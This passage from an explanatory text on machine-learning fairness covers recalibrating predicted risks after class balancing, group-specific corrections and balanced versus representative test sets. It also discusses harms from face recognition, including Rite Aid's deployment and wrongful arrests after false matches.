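The choice between equal error rates and calibration depends on the harm an error causes. The chest X-ray study favours equal rates of missed disease, even though the diseases are not equally common in all groups, because a sick patient whom the software overlooks misses out on treatment however rare the disease is in that patient's group. Calibration may matter more when a doctor weighs the predicted risk itself against a drug's side effects.

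### Restoring probabilities after balancing

Balancing outcomes in the training set also damages calibration, whether the developer uses SMOTE or simple oversampling. If 10% of real patients are sick but half of the training set is, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to an actual risk of 10%.

The distortion has a simple form. Balancing changes how many sick and healthy people the model sees, but not what sick or healthy people look like, so it multiplies the odds of disease by the same factor for everyone. Let $s$ be the model's prediction, $\pi$ the real base rate and $\pi_t$ the base rate in the training set. The corrected probability $p$ satisfies

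$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}.$$

With $\pi=0.1$ and $\pi_t=0.5$, the last fraction is 1/9. A prediction of 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which the correction turns into 1 to 9, or 10%. It also turns 20% into 2.7%, 80% into 31% and 90% into 50%.

The correction doesn't change how the model ranks patients. A cut-off of 50% on the uncorrected scale flags the same people as a cut-off of 10% on the corrected one. A cut-off of 10% is the best choice when missing a sick patient is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who balances the outcomes and keeps the usual cut-off of 50% has therefore weighted the two errors this way, perhaps without knowing it.

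Groups with different base rates need different corrections to their predicted risks. Suppose 20% of group A and 5% of group B are sick, the groups are equal in size, and the developer balances outcomes to 50% within each. A prediction of 50% then means a risk of 20% in A and 5% in B. A single correction based on the overall rate of 12.5% would turn both into 12.5%, which overstates B's risk two and a half times. Correcting each group separately requires knowing each patient's group when the model is in use. Giving a group more weight while keeping its own ratio of sick to healthy people avoids the need for correction, provided the model can take the group into account.

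The formula assumes that the model learned the balanced data correctly. A network that has memorised its training set may also be overconfident, in which case the developer has to fit a correction to held-out records with the real mix of outcomes. The intensive-care study showed that one such correction curve can be unreliable for small groups when only 200 records are available.

### Whether a balanced sample misrepresents the world

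Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, object to curated data more generally. They argue that when groups really differ in how often an outcome occurs, an accurate model will produce different results for them, and a method that makes the results alike must introduce errors. They criticise targeted data collection because it produces a sample far from the real distribution. If the developer curates the test set in the same way, the measured accuracy may not hold once the model is in use.

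Poe and El Mestari illustrate this with artificial data. In one dataset, 80% of one group and 20% of the other had the favourable outcome. Techniques for removing differences between groups changed the data drastically, and the most thorough one made the two groups overlap completely. But they measured only how the data changed, not the accuracy of a model trained on the altered data, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the techniques would do.

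Their argument is sound for demographic parity, which requires the model to predict an outcome equally often in every group. It is much weaker against collecting data to close a performance gap, which was the aim of Chen and colleagues, whom they criticise. More examples from a group can reduce the variance of the model's predictions for that group, and the group's base rate in the data stays the same if the developer recruits its members at random. Rolf and colleagues' work on allocation also showed that a training set with the population's group proportions usually does not give the lowest average loss for that population.

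The warning about average accuracy is correct for testing. In the 10,000-example case, the average error is 4.8% on a representative test set and 12% on one with equal numbers from each group. The 12% figure does not describe how the system will perform in use.

A balanced test set measures group B's error far more precisely than a representative one. With 1,000 test examples, a representative sample includes about 50 people from B, and chance alone typically moves their measured error by nearly 6 points. A balanced sample includes 500, which cuts this to under 2 points. The developer can then report each group's error and weight the two by their population shares to estimate the average error across the population. Buolamwini and Gebru's audit used this kind of test set.

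The weighting works only if the people sampled from each group are typical of it. Photographs of politicians, for instance, may be easier to classify than pictures from a street camera, and adjusting group shares will not correct for that. Poe and El Mestari's worry about unrepresentative samples therefore applies most strongly to how developers choose people within a group.

### Accurate systems aimed at one group

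A model with no performance gap can still harm one group more because of where an organisation uses it. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition cameras to spot suspected shoplifters from 2012 to 2020, mostly in stores in non-white neighbourhoods. Because of false matches, staff confronted customers, sometimes expelled them and searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the company used poor photographs and trained its staff poorly. Federal regulators banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years, noting that false matches were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

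Better training data might have reduced those errors, but it would not have changed where the cameras were placed. Suppose the software wrongly flags one visitor in 1,000 at every store, and a company installs it in 80 stores in non-white neighbourhoods and 20 stores elsewhere, all equally busy. The non-white neighbourhoods then have four times as many false alarms, although the performance gap is zero. Halving the error rate would halve the number of false alarms but leave the ratio at four to one.

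Police also make mistakes with face recognition that no training set can correct. By March 2026, the federation had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after a false match, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and police had no supporting evidence. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The federation says that having a person check each match is not enough, because the software is often more accurate than people and tends to fail on pictures that people also find hard.

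Kusner and Loftus argue that some problems should not have an algorithmic solution. Their example is predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. They write that a more accurate version would not resolve many of the ethical concerns about the criminal legal system, and that its improved accuracy could hide structural problems. They consider it a warning sign when a characteristic such as ethnic origin influences nearly every variable in the data. On this view, such a system should be abandoned rather than improved with more data.

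The case for improving face recognition starts from the people its errors harm today. While police and shops use it, a developer who refuses to reduce false matches for Black people leaves them to face more of these errors. The technology also has uses that many people want. Police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and millions of people unlock their phones with it every day. When a phone fails to recognise its owner's face, more varied training data is a direct remedy.

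The two arguments apply to different harms, which differ in whether they would persist if the software never made a mistake. Gatlin would not have been jailed if the software were always correct, so accuracy matters a great deal in his case. Flawless software could still concentrate surveillance on a few neighbourhoods, and greater accuracy may make that harm worse by encouraging wider use.

The federation recommends improving both the software and how it is used, and restricting face recognition where the likely harm outweighs the benefit. It considers rules on use much easier to introduce in the near term than a technical fix, because the training sets are so large that developers struggle even to know who is in them. A police force could immediately stop searching with blurred or partly hidden faces and require independent evidence before any arrest, while developers continue to collect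 the photographs that their systems lack.
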